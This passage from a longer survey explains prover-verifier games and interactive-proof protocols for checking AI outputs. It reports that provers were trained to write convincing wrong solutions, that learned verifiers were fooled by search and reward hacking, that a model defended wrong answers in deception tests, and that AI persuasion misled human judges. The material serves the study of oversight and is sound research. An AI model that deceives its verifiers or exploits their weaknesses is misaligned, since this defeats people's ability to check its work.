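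If the verifier commits first to a rule that accepts only valid proofs, the prover's best reply is to send a valid proof whenever one exists. A verifier with a worse rule would gain by switching to it. So if a perfect rule is available, the players are in equilibrium exactly when their protocol is complete and sound.

Training may not reach such an equilibrium, so Anil and colleagues tested a trained verifier on small images that each contained a red or a blue plus sign. The verifier could see only part of the image, and the prover told it where to look. After training, they froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. They also used an optimizer to search for misleading messages. On a scale where 1 means that no false claim got through, the verifier scored 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the optimized messages. A verifier that had trained with a cooperative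 prover scored 0 on both tests.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, played the game at OpenAI with word problems from school mathematics. Both players were models from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. A prompt told the prover which of two roles to play. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that did. Each round had two stages:

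1. The researchers trained a fresh verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples came from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. They trained a fresh prover in both roles against that verifier, then added its solutions to the examples for the next round.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example of how the sneaky solutions changed between rounds. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky solution multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. In round 3, the multiplication was correct, but the solution was based on a misreading of the question. It made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which gave 15 for Shawna and 75 for her father.

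If the two roles write in different styles, the verifier can also score well by recognizing the style instead of looking for errors. In the first round, a very small network learned to tell the roles apart almost perfectly, but by the last round it did little better than chance. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that depended more on whether a solution was correct or incorrect, as its role required, than on whether it convinced the verifier. With this reward, the styles stayed easy to distinguish, and the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool.

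The method worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but training became unstable at a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

### The effect on human judges

The game was meant to make solutions easier for people to check. Seventy-five contractors made 15,983 judgments, with a limit of 45 seconds each. For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues had trained another prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. After the last round, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more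 of them were correct.

There is much less evidence about how well people judge the sneaky prover's solutions. It comes from a pilot in which ten people had a minute per solution and became less accurate in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. If the decline is real, the game also trained a model to write mistakes that people find harder to spot.

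### The legibility tax

Training the helpful prover to write clearly lowered its accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that it solved about 60 percent of the problems, compared with 80 percent for the model trained only on right answers. One likely reason is that the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. A model that tries several approaches before it finds an answer may need long, untidy notes, and the verifier's scores discourage it from writing them.

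In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) looked for a similar conflict in newer models that write out their reasoning before answering. They took 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models, gave the opening part of each to a weaker model, and measured how often that model could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 for usefulness. But Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the next most accurate, ranked first, so a highly accurate model can still write reasoning that a weaker model can use.

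Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by giving the two jobs to separate models. They first train a solver only to get right answers, then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's solutions for the verifier, again in two roles. In the faithful role, it has to keep the solver's answer and make it convincing. In the sneaky role, it has to make a wrong answer convincing, and it receives the right answer so that it can avoid giving it.

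This also changes what completeness means. In the OpenAI version, a complete protocol needs a prover that solves every problem, which no real model does. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the faithful translation whenever the solver's answer is right. They prove that if the verifier commits first, the players are in equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and the protocol is complete and sound. The faithful translator would lose its reward if it changed an answer, and the sneaky translator could gain by sending any wrong solution that the verifier would accept.

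The experiments used Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) as the solver and translator, and Qwen2 (1.5 billion parameters) as the verifier. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Prover from the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. However, Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also note that the prover in the ordinary game could not reason privately before it wrote its proof, which may partly explain its low score.

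The solver was wrong on 43 percent of the problems, and the translator's job was to present those answers faithfully too. The user therefore depends on the verifier to reject them.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

In all these games the prover sends one message, like a certificate. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) extends the game so that the verifier can also ask questions. It describes earlier proposals and its own in one framework, where the designer chooses the number of provers, who can talk to whom, and for how long. The table shows what each protocol could prove with ideal players.

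| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Claims it could prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Anil and colleagues | 1 | one message | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | 2 | one message | MA |
| Debate | 2 | many rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | 1 | many rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof with separated provers | 2 | many rounds | claims with certificates of exponential length |

The separated provers cannot communicate while they are being questioned, as in the result of Babai, Fortnow and Lund. Hammond and Adam-Day also describe zero-knowledge versions. These add an opponent that tries to learn from the prover and a simulator that tries to imitate the conversation between the two without the prover's help. Training rewards the prover when the imitation is hard to distinguish from the real conversation.

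They also found a gap in the earlier equilibrium theorem, which assumes that a perfect verifier exists. Ordinary interactive proofs allow a small chance of error, so the theorem can fail for them. Suppose one verifier is wrong 1 percent of the time on every question, while another is always wrong on one question in 1,000 and never wrong on the rest. The second has the lower average error, 0.1 percent, so training to minimize average error would select it. But it isn't sound, because a prover can reliably get it to accept a false answer on the questions it always gets wrong.

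Hammond and Adam-Day therefore score the players on the question where the verifier does worst. With this score, if the problem has a valid interactive proof, the players are in approximate equilibrium exactly when they have found one.

The protocols were tested on two tasks. In the first, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs with about ten vertices were isomorphic, and its network design limited how well it could do this alone. With one prover and several rounds, it became almost perfect. It could pick a vertex in one graph and ask the prover for the matching vertex in the other. It did not improve in the one-message game, where it could not ask questions. It also did not improve in debate or in the version with separated provers, perhaps because the question-and-answer method is harder to learn with two provers.

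The second task was to decide whether a Python program met a description in ordinary language. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o served as the provers and the smaller GPT-4o mini as the verifier. The neural interactive proofs with one and two provers did best, and were about 11 percent more accurate than a verifier trained alone. But the lone verifier also became much more accurate when the training procedure was changed to sometimes replace the verifier's guess with the true answer. Part of the original gap may therefore be due to how the lone verifier was trained rather than to the value of asking questions.

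### Provers the verifier has not met

A theorem bounds the sum-check protocol's chance of error against every possible prover, but a learned verifier has only been tested against particular provers. If it rejects all 300 wrong solutions in a test against a sneaky prover, its designers can be 95 percent confident that it accepts fewer than 1 percent of that prover's wrong solutions. The test gives no bound for a different prover, which may make kinds of mistakes that were absent from the verifier's training and testing.

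Kirchner and colleagues therefore ask only that the verifier resist provers with the same size, design and training as the one whose solutions it will check. They say there is no simple way to test it against even all of these. They trained new provers solely to fool the verifier. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. When the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's compute, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round 4.

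A network that misjudges a particular solution will usually misjudge it again, so repeating the check doesn't help as it does when Arthur checks a matrix product with fresh coin flips. If the network accepts one wrong solution in 10,000, a prover with its own copy can write a million wrong ones, find about 100 that pass, and send the best of them. Keeping the verifier secret and limiting the number of attempts make this harder, but the prover might still guess the verifier's weaknesses from similar models.

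*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) measures the effect of such a search over computer programs. A learned verifier chose the program it scored highest from a growing pool. The true quality of its choices rose until the pool held about 512 programs, then fell to 0.104, while the scores it gave them kept rising. A measure of its soundness dropped from 1.00 to 0.13. A checker that ran the programs made better choices as the pool grew, reaching a true quality of 0.831 with 2,048 programs.

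Training a model against a learned verifier is also a search for the verifier's weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews cases in which models found such weaknesses during reinforcement learning, including one where the verifier had withstood an earlier kind of attack. Developers still use learned verifiers to provide rewards. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains one to grade written proofs, then uses its grades to train a proof writer. The writer was a poor substitute for a separate verifier because it tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier found faults.

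### Stronger opponents and stricter verifiers

One response is to train the verifier against stronger opponents. Hammond and Adam-Day propose a third network that searches for the questions on which the verifier does worst, so that the verifier can't neglect rare cases. If this network and the prover always found the best attack, the result would match the classical guarantee, but real networks find only some attacks. Hammond and Adam-Day did not use this method in their experiments, though they did count the questions on which the verifier failed in all ten attempts. Most of the protocols had fewer such questions than a verifier trained alone, but did not eliminate them.

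Training a stronger opponent also means training a model to deceive. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that this skill could carry over to deceiving people, and that nobody should treat their current methods as a guarantee of safety. The training also needs problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody can tell the verifier which solutions were wrong. For questions that no person can answer, designers would have to hope that a verifier trained on easier ones still works.

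Designers can also correct the verifier while it is in use. In another experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, the researchers repeatedly ran the programs that the verifier rated highest and added the results to its training data. The quality of its choices rose from 0.154 to 0.306, while an unchanged verifier's fell to 0.125. This method repairs a weakness only after the verifier has accepted a bad answer, which may be too late if one such answer can do great harm.

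*Verify to Amplify* (2026) shows that a more cautious verifier, which rejects whatever it is unsure about, can make far more mistakes while it learns. Suppose that one of 1,024 candidate rules correctly separates valid from invalid steps of reasoning, and the verifier has to learn which one. If it follows the majority of the rules that have been right so far, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most 10 mistakes. If it must never accept an invalid step, it has to reject any step that even one remaining rule rejects. Each wrongly rejected step may then eliminate only one rule, so in the worst case the verifier makes 1,023 mistakes. The guarantee that it never accepts an invalid step also depends on the correct rule being among the candidates, which nobody can assume for a neural network that reads ordinary language.

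### Falling back on fixed checks

The remaining reply is to give the learned part of the verifier as little to judge as possible. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FormalJudge*, do this for AI agents that carry out tasks. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most 800 dollars, with a hotel from the day of arrival. The check has three steps:

1. A language model turns the request into separate conditions, such as "the total is at most 800 dollars" and "the hotel booking does not start before the flight arrives".
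2. A program reads the prices and dates from the agent's records. The language model answers only the factual questions that the program can't.
3. A fixed logical checker combines the facts. If the total is 750 dollars but the hotel starts on 15 March and the flight arrives on 16 March, it rejects the booking.

The logical check does not use the agent's own explanation, so a persuasive argument cannot change how the checker combines the facts. Zhou and colleagues also found that a 7-billion-parameter judge detected deception by 72-billion-parameter agents with over 90 percent accuracy. In tests with a larger judge, the method agreed with the reference verdicts more often than the same model did when asked for an overall judgment.

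Those reference verdicts came from a vote among three leading models, so a lie that fooled most of them would count as honest. The agents also had not trained against this judge. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to convince a smaller, untrained verifier of wrong answers and succeeded in 6.1 to 9.1 percent of runs, but it used only two deceptive strategies. Neither test shows how well its verifier would do against a prover that had spent months looking for weaknesses in it.

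With fixed checks, the prover can also exploit two kinds of mistake by the language model. The model may omit a condition when it translates the request, much as Koomullil's written conditions missed a third of the unsafe actions. It may also get a fact wrong, for example by relying on a file where the agent has written a false arrival date.

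## A person as the verifier

Someone who asks an AI for advice often has no trained verifier and no formal statement to check, so she questions the advisor herself. In the contract protocols, a program did the verifying and used the lawyer only as an oracle, whose answers counted as correct. A person acting as the verifier chooses the questions and compares the answers with the evidence, and she can get a comparison wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, published by Baotong Zhang, Dean Foster and João Sedoc in September 2026, describes a protocol that allows for such mistakes.

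### The protocol

The main example is a conference schedule. A language model generates the schedule along with a claim that it has no conflicts, and the organizer has to decide whether to accept the claim.

1. The organizer fixes the schedule and her records of who is available when. Before the conversation starts, she lists every requirement the schedule has to meet.
2. She chooses δ, the highest chance of accepting a false claim that she will tolerate, and the number of rounds she has the patience for.
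3. In each round she asks about one requirement, such as whether Lee can attend both of Lee's sessions. The model points to the relevant entries, and she compares them with her own records.
4. If a check fails, she rejects the claim at once. If Lee's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and Lee's panel starts at 10:15, the review is over.
5. If a check passes, she multiplies a running evidence value, which starts at 1, by a factor that she set before the round.
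6. She accepts when the value reaches 1/δ, and rejects if she runs out of rounds first.

She can also ask for explanations. These use up rounds but add no evidence.

Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check she carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that she carries it out correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), and the factor is 1 divided by this bound. With δ at 5 percent, she accepts once the value reaches 20. If q is 1/2 and she makes no mistakes, each pass doubles the value, so she accepts after five passes, when it is 32. If she carries out only 90 percent of checks correctly, five passes bring the value to 19.9, so she needs a sixth.

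### The two guarantees

The first theorem covers soundness. If the claim is false, the probability that the evidence ever reaches 1/δ during the review is at most δ, whatever the model does.

The proof treats the evidence as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 dollar and stakes everything on each check passing. When the claim is false, the odds are at best fair, so a round never increases the gambler's money on average. If the gambler could reach 20 dollars more than one time in 20 and then stop, the average would exceed 1 dollar, which is impossible with such odds. The organizer can therefore stop as soon as she reaches the threshold without raising her risk above δ. An ordinary statistical test, planned for a fixed number of checks, loses its guarantee if she looks at the result after every check and stops when it suits her.

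The argument also holds if she chooses each question based on the conversation so far, as long as her value of q is correct after every possible conversation. This condition is hard to meet if the model's answers guide her questions. A model with information about Lee's conflict can draw her attention to the catering, and questions about catering will never expose the conflict.

Zhang and colleagues therefore have the person reserve a fixed share of questions for random draws from the full list. The model receives only the question, so it can't tell which ones she drew at random. She can choose the rest based on her suspicions, but each pass counts only for as much evidence as the random share justifies. For a schedule with 100 requirements, a person who gets 90 percent of checks right needs 332 passes if every question is random, and 1,663 if only a fifth are.

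The second theorem covers completeness. Let a be the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer in a round. A true claim is then accepted with probability at least (a × c) raised to the number of rounds she needs. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but it also gives the model or the person another chance to make a mistake that sinks a true claim. The soundness target therefore sets a minimum number of rounds and the completeness target sets a maximum, and sometimes no number meets both.

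Neither theorem requires the slips in different rounds to be independent, but both rely on bounds that hold after every possible conversation. If the organizer is tired by round 40, c has to account for her accuracy in that round. The guarantees cover only one review of one claim, so the risk grows with repeated attempts. A model with a 5 percent chance each time of getting a false schedule accepted has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts.

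### A schedule with one conflict

Suppose the schedule must meet 20 requirements and violates one of them. A random check finds the violation one time in 20, so q is 95 percent. Even if the organizer never makes a mistake, she needs 59 rounds to bring the chance of accepting the schedule below 5 percent. Checking all 20 requirements would take her about a third of the time.

Suppose she gets 2 percent of checks wrong. She then needs one more round, and a schedule without conflicts passes all 60 only about 30 percent of the time. The table compares this with other ways of using her time. It assumes that her mistakes are independent and do as much harm as possible. On a good schedule, every mistake makes a requirement seem violated, and on the bad one, a mistake changes a result only if it hides the real violation.

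| Method | Comparisons | Accepts the bad schedule | Accepts a good schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random requirement per round | 60 | 4.9% | 30% |
| A random half of the list, five times | about 50 | 3.5% | 37% |
| Every requirement once | 20 | 2% | 67% |
| Every requirement once, with a second look at any failure | 20 or slightly more | 4% | 99% |

The last method does far better because it breaks the protocol's rule of rejecting at the first failure. But checking again helps only if the verifier's first mistake was an accident. If the model worded its answer so that she misread it, she may well misread it again.

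Random checks are more likely to expose a false claim when it is false in many places. If the schedule violated five of the 20 requirements, an organizer who made no mistakes would need only 11 rounds. But a deceptive model is least likely to be caught if it includes only one conflict.

### Five matrix checks

In the other worked example in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the person uses Freivalds' check to verify the product of two 20 by 20 matrices. Any wrong product fails at least half of these checks, so q is 1/2. Zhang and colleagues assume that the model answers adequately 99 percent of the time and that the person carries out each check correctly about 99 percent of the time. After five checks, she accepts a wrong product with probability at most 3.3 percent and a correct one with probability at least 91 percent. Only a review of exactly five checks is guaranteed to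 meet their targets of at most 5 percent for a wrong product and at least 90 percent for a correct one. Four checks leave a 6.5 percent chance of accepting a wrong product, and with six, the guaranteed probability of accepting a correct one falls below 90 percent.

They compare this with multiplying the matrices directly for the same total effort. The direct method catches every error if she does it correctly, but they assume she does so only 93.8 percent of the time, so she could accept a wrong product 6.2 percent of the time. This comparison depends on error rates that nobody has measured. If direct multiplication is half as demanding as they assume, it also meets both targets.

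The two examples differ mainly in how much of the claim each check covers. A schedule with one conflict looks correct in 19 of 20 places. In Freivalds' check, every number in the result combines a whole row of the matrix, so a single wrong entry shows up for at least half of the random columns. Spot checks therefore suit a claim only if it can be put in a form where a random check is likely to catch any falsehood. The sum-check protocol uses polynomials for this purpose, and the rewindable protocol uses error-correcting codes.

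The organizer can give her schedule this property by checking a random half of the list each time, since the half includes the violation 50 percent of the time. But she then makes about ten comparisons per check and gains little, as the table shows. Freivalds' check takes little work because arithmetic combines all the entries at once. A program can do that arithmetic, which also removes most of a person's chances to make a mistake. A person's judgments usually can't be combined this way, which is also why sum-check failed for the lawyer's answers about the contract.

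### Tests with a model as the verifier

Nobody has yet tested the protocol with people. In May 2026, the same three researchers had run a looser version with two language models, described in *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026). One model, the prover, chose an answer to a multiple-choice question and supported it with three to five separate claims. The other, the verifier, then accepted the answer, rejected it, or challenged the weakest claim, for up to 12 turns. The researchers tested whether answers that the verifier accepted and the prover never changed were right more often than the rest.

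They used 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection written by experts.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Right when accepted unchanged | Right otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% |
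| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% |

The figures for Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA Diamond vary between sets of runs. In the May paper's main results, 84.2 percent of accepted answers were correct. The September paper uses the runs in the table.

On the harder questions, Haiku accepted 32 percent of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 25 percent of the right ones, so a user could infer almost nothing from its acceptance about whether an answer was right. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate at all. A person questioning an expert in an unfamiliar field could easily do the same.

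The Gemini pair shows a different weakness. Its answers were nearly always right, whether or not the verifier accepted them. When GPT-5.5-pro replaced Flash-Lite as the verifier, the average number of challenges rose from 1.9 to 14.3. Accepted answers were right as often as before, but the accuracy of the rest fell to 80 percent, which made the verdict more informative.

A much simpler method did about as well on GPQA Diamond. When Sonnet answered each question eight times, all eight answers agreed on 72 percent of the questions, and 91.5 percent of those answers were right. The two methods caught different mistakes. Of the 12 questions on which all eight answers agreed and were wrong, the verifier did not accept the answer on eight. Asking eight times offers no protection against a deliberately misleading advisor, which can give the same false answer each time.

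All these provers were trying to answer correctly. In the deception tests by Zhang and colleagues, Sonnet had the right answers to the GPQA Diamond questions but defended wrong ones. Haiku, which was not told this, accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. It accepted 18 when Sonnet was also told that its verifier was a smaller model, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Haiku had accepted a larger share of Sonnet's honest mistakes, 7 out of 47. This doesn't show that lies are easier to catch, because Sonnet made its honest mistakes on questions that were hard for it, and probably for Haiku too, while the deception test included all the easy ones. An advisor that could choose when to lie would do so on the hard questions.

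None of these rates can serve as q or c in the theorems, because Haiku just decided whether it was convinced, without drawing random checks from a fixed list or keeping an evidence value. The tests also can't show how often a person misreads a record, whether she gets careless after 20 questions, or whether small checks are easier for her than one large one. Zhang and colleagues propose having people review the same claims in three ways: all at once, in small steps with the evidence laid out in advance, and in small steps with evidence from the model on request. This would separate the benefit of smaller steps from the benefit of conversation.

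### When a single advisor argues for a wrong answer

There is more evidence on what happens when people simply listen to an advisor and decide. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test called consultancy, in which an advisor argues for one of two answers and a judge asks the advisor questions before choosing. The advisor argues for the right answer half the time. Here, the judges had to answer questions about science-fiction stories that only the advisors could read. The advisors were people, many of them from a university debating team. Judges chose correctly 74 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent when two advisors debated.

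Later experiments used AI advisors. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), people chose the wrong answer in 22 percent of consultancies and 12 percent of debates. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 with 60.0 percent accuracy when they had one advisor and 70.1 percent when they had two. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covered scientific topics that few people know about. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate but changed little with one advisor, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

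These averages combine advisors who were right with advisors who were wrong. In the results of Rahman and colleagues, judges' accuracy rose from about 62 to 84 percent when the advisor was right and fell from about 61 to 37 percent when the advisor was wrong. Only 49 percent of the judges who started with the right answer kept it after an advisor argued against it.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, also measured how people do with no advisor. They paid people for correct answers to a quiz. Those who worked alone got 70.2 percent right. People got 82.4 percent right when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer and 55.1 percent when it argued for a wrong one. On these figures, listening to an advisor is better than working alone only if the advisor is truthful more than about 55 percent of the time.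 This estimate is rough because each person met both kinds of argument in the same quiz and could learn to be suspicious. Clearly, though, listening to a hostile advisor and then deciding is not a safe way to use advice, even for people who know, as these people did, that their partner may not be helpful.

Part of the problem is that the advisor chooses the evidence. Michael and colleagues attribute 52 percent of the errors in their consultancies to advisors who hid or blurred the relevant passages. In the 2024 experiment, advisors who were wrong quoted passages that seemed to support them and avoided ones that refuted them. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's protocol takes this choice away from the advisor. The organizer draws the requirement from her own list and looks it up in her own records, and no argument adds to the evidence value.

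A weaker AI judge had similar trouble. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged the questions used by Carro and colleagues, a single advisor lowered its accuracy from 84.4 to 76.6 percent. Debate helped people but didn't reliably help such models.

### What the person has to read

A persuasive advisor can still affect the protocol through c, the chance that the person carries out a check correctly. The value used for c has to be valid whatever the advisor writes, including accurate answers laid out to make the comparison confusing. An error rate measured with a cooperative model is therefore weak evidence of the error rate with a hostile one.

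Persuasion experiments suggest how large this problem could be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, in text conversations about British policy. The AI systems shifted people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message, against the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 such claims and was only as persuasive as debaters who had trained against it.

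The people in these conversations were largely unable to tell when the claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their feeling that the other side had lied or made things up. This suggests that a person shouldn't rely on noticing that something is wrong with a message. The results don't give a value for c, because opinions on policy differ from comparisons of two times in a timetable.

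Limits on length and speed are easy to enforce, and the protocol already limits length. They make the advisor less persuasive, but an AI under both limits still shifted people's opinions as much as the best human group did.

A stronger defence is to let a program read whatever it can, such as a matrix or the replies in a sum-check, and show the person only the verdict. Wyeth's channel for mathematical proofs does this. In the schedule review, the model's answer can consist of two entry numbers. The program rejects anything else, fetches the entries from the organizer's own files and compares the times. But a program that can do this can also check all 20 requirements in an instant, so the random draws and the conversation are no longer needed.

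The person still has to read the claim and any text whose meaning she has to judge. She should write the claim herself before the advisor says anything. A lawyer can't assess a clause without reading it, even if the advisor drafted it to mislead her. But she can read it without the advisor's commentary and check its references against the original documents, so that a false summary doesn't shape her reading.

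Explanations add no evidence in the protocol, but they are the hardest messages to do without, because an organizer who doesn't understand an entry may be unable to check it. If a colleague asks for the explanations and the organizer carries out the checks, a misleading explanation can affect which questions they ask but has less influence on how she judges the answers. The random draws then limit the damage from badly chosen questions.

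Dividing the work further also causes problems. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.
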